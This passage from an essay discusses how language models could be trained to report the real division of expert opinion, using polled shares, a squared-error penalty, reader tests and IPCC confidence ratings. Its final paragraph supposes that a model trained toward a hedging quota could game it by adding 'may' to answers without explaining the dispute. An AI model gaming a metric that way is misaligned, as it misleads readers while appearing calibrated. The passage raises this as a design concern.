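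The correction step doesn't fix this, because it is trained on questions with an answer key. Experts agree on most of these questions, so nearly all the uncertainty in the training data comes from the model's ignorance. Live expert disputes and value disagreements have no agreed answer to put in the key.

Training a model to convey disagreement would require questions labelled with the actual division of expert opinion. The model could predict the shares who agree, are uncertain and disagree, and receive a penalty for its errors:

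penalty = (error in agree)² + (error in uncertain)² + (error in disagree)².

If the true shares are 38%, 27% and 36%, a prediction of 40%, 25% and 35% gets a penalty of 0.0009, while one of 90%, 5% and 5% gets about 0.41. This rewards predicting the split accurately, whichever side the model's own answers favor.

The model would also have to convey that knowledge to readers. Developers could train it with the reader test proposed earlier, rewarding answers that help readers accurately estimate how experts divide. Disagreements about values would need their own label, and answers would be rewarded when readers correctly judge that better evidence wouldn't end the dispute. Human readers are expensive, but replacing them with language models would be risky unless the models draw the same conclusions from a text as people do.

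Some suitable data already exist. The Clark Center's polls show how economists divide, and the IPCC's reports contain many statements with confidence levels. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) uses such statements to test whether models can judge how confident climate experts are. But a confidence level combines evidence and agreement, so a model trained on it could learn that a finding is doubtful without learning whether experts disagree. IPCC authors also leave out most findings in which they have very low confidence, which removes many doubtful cases. Where they rate evidence and agreement separately, those ratings would be better labels.

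Researchers who train models to judge subjective texts face a similar problem. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) explains that early studies usually reduced people's different judgements to a majority vote, while newer ones try to preserve the disagreement. Preserving disagreement would also apply to expert polls, although the people who label subjective texts aren't necessarily experts.

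Polls cover only a small fraction of the questions people ask, so developers will be tempted to estimate disagreement automatically. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) search Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google for evidence on a claim and on its negation. A model then judges the claim separately using each source, and large differences in its confidence suggest that the sources disagree.

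Searching for both sides is a good idea, but the negations can go wrong. One of their examples negates "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" as "95% of perinatal mortality is not due to low birth weight", which makes the same claim. Even with evidence from all three sources, the models judged only about 60% of biomedical claims correctly. Many apparent disagreements could therefore come from poor searches or mistaken judgements, and a model trained on them might learn to report disputes that don't exist.

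Rewarding hedges would take even less effort, but it would be a worse approach. Madras and colleagues assume in their audit that a well-calibrated model hedges on contested topics at least 67% of the time. That threshold is reasonable for finding suspicious cases, but a model trained to meet it could add "may" to two-thirds of its answers on those topics without telling readers who disagrees or why.
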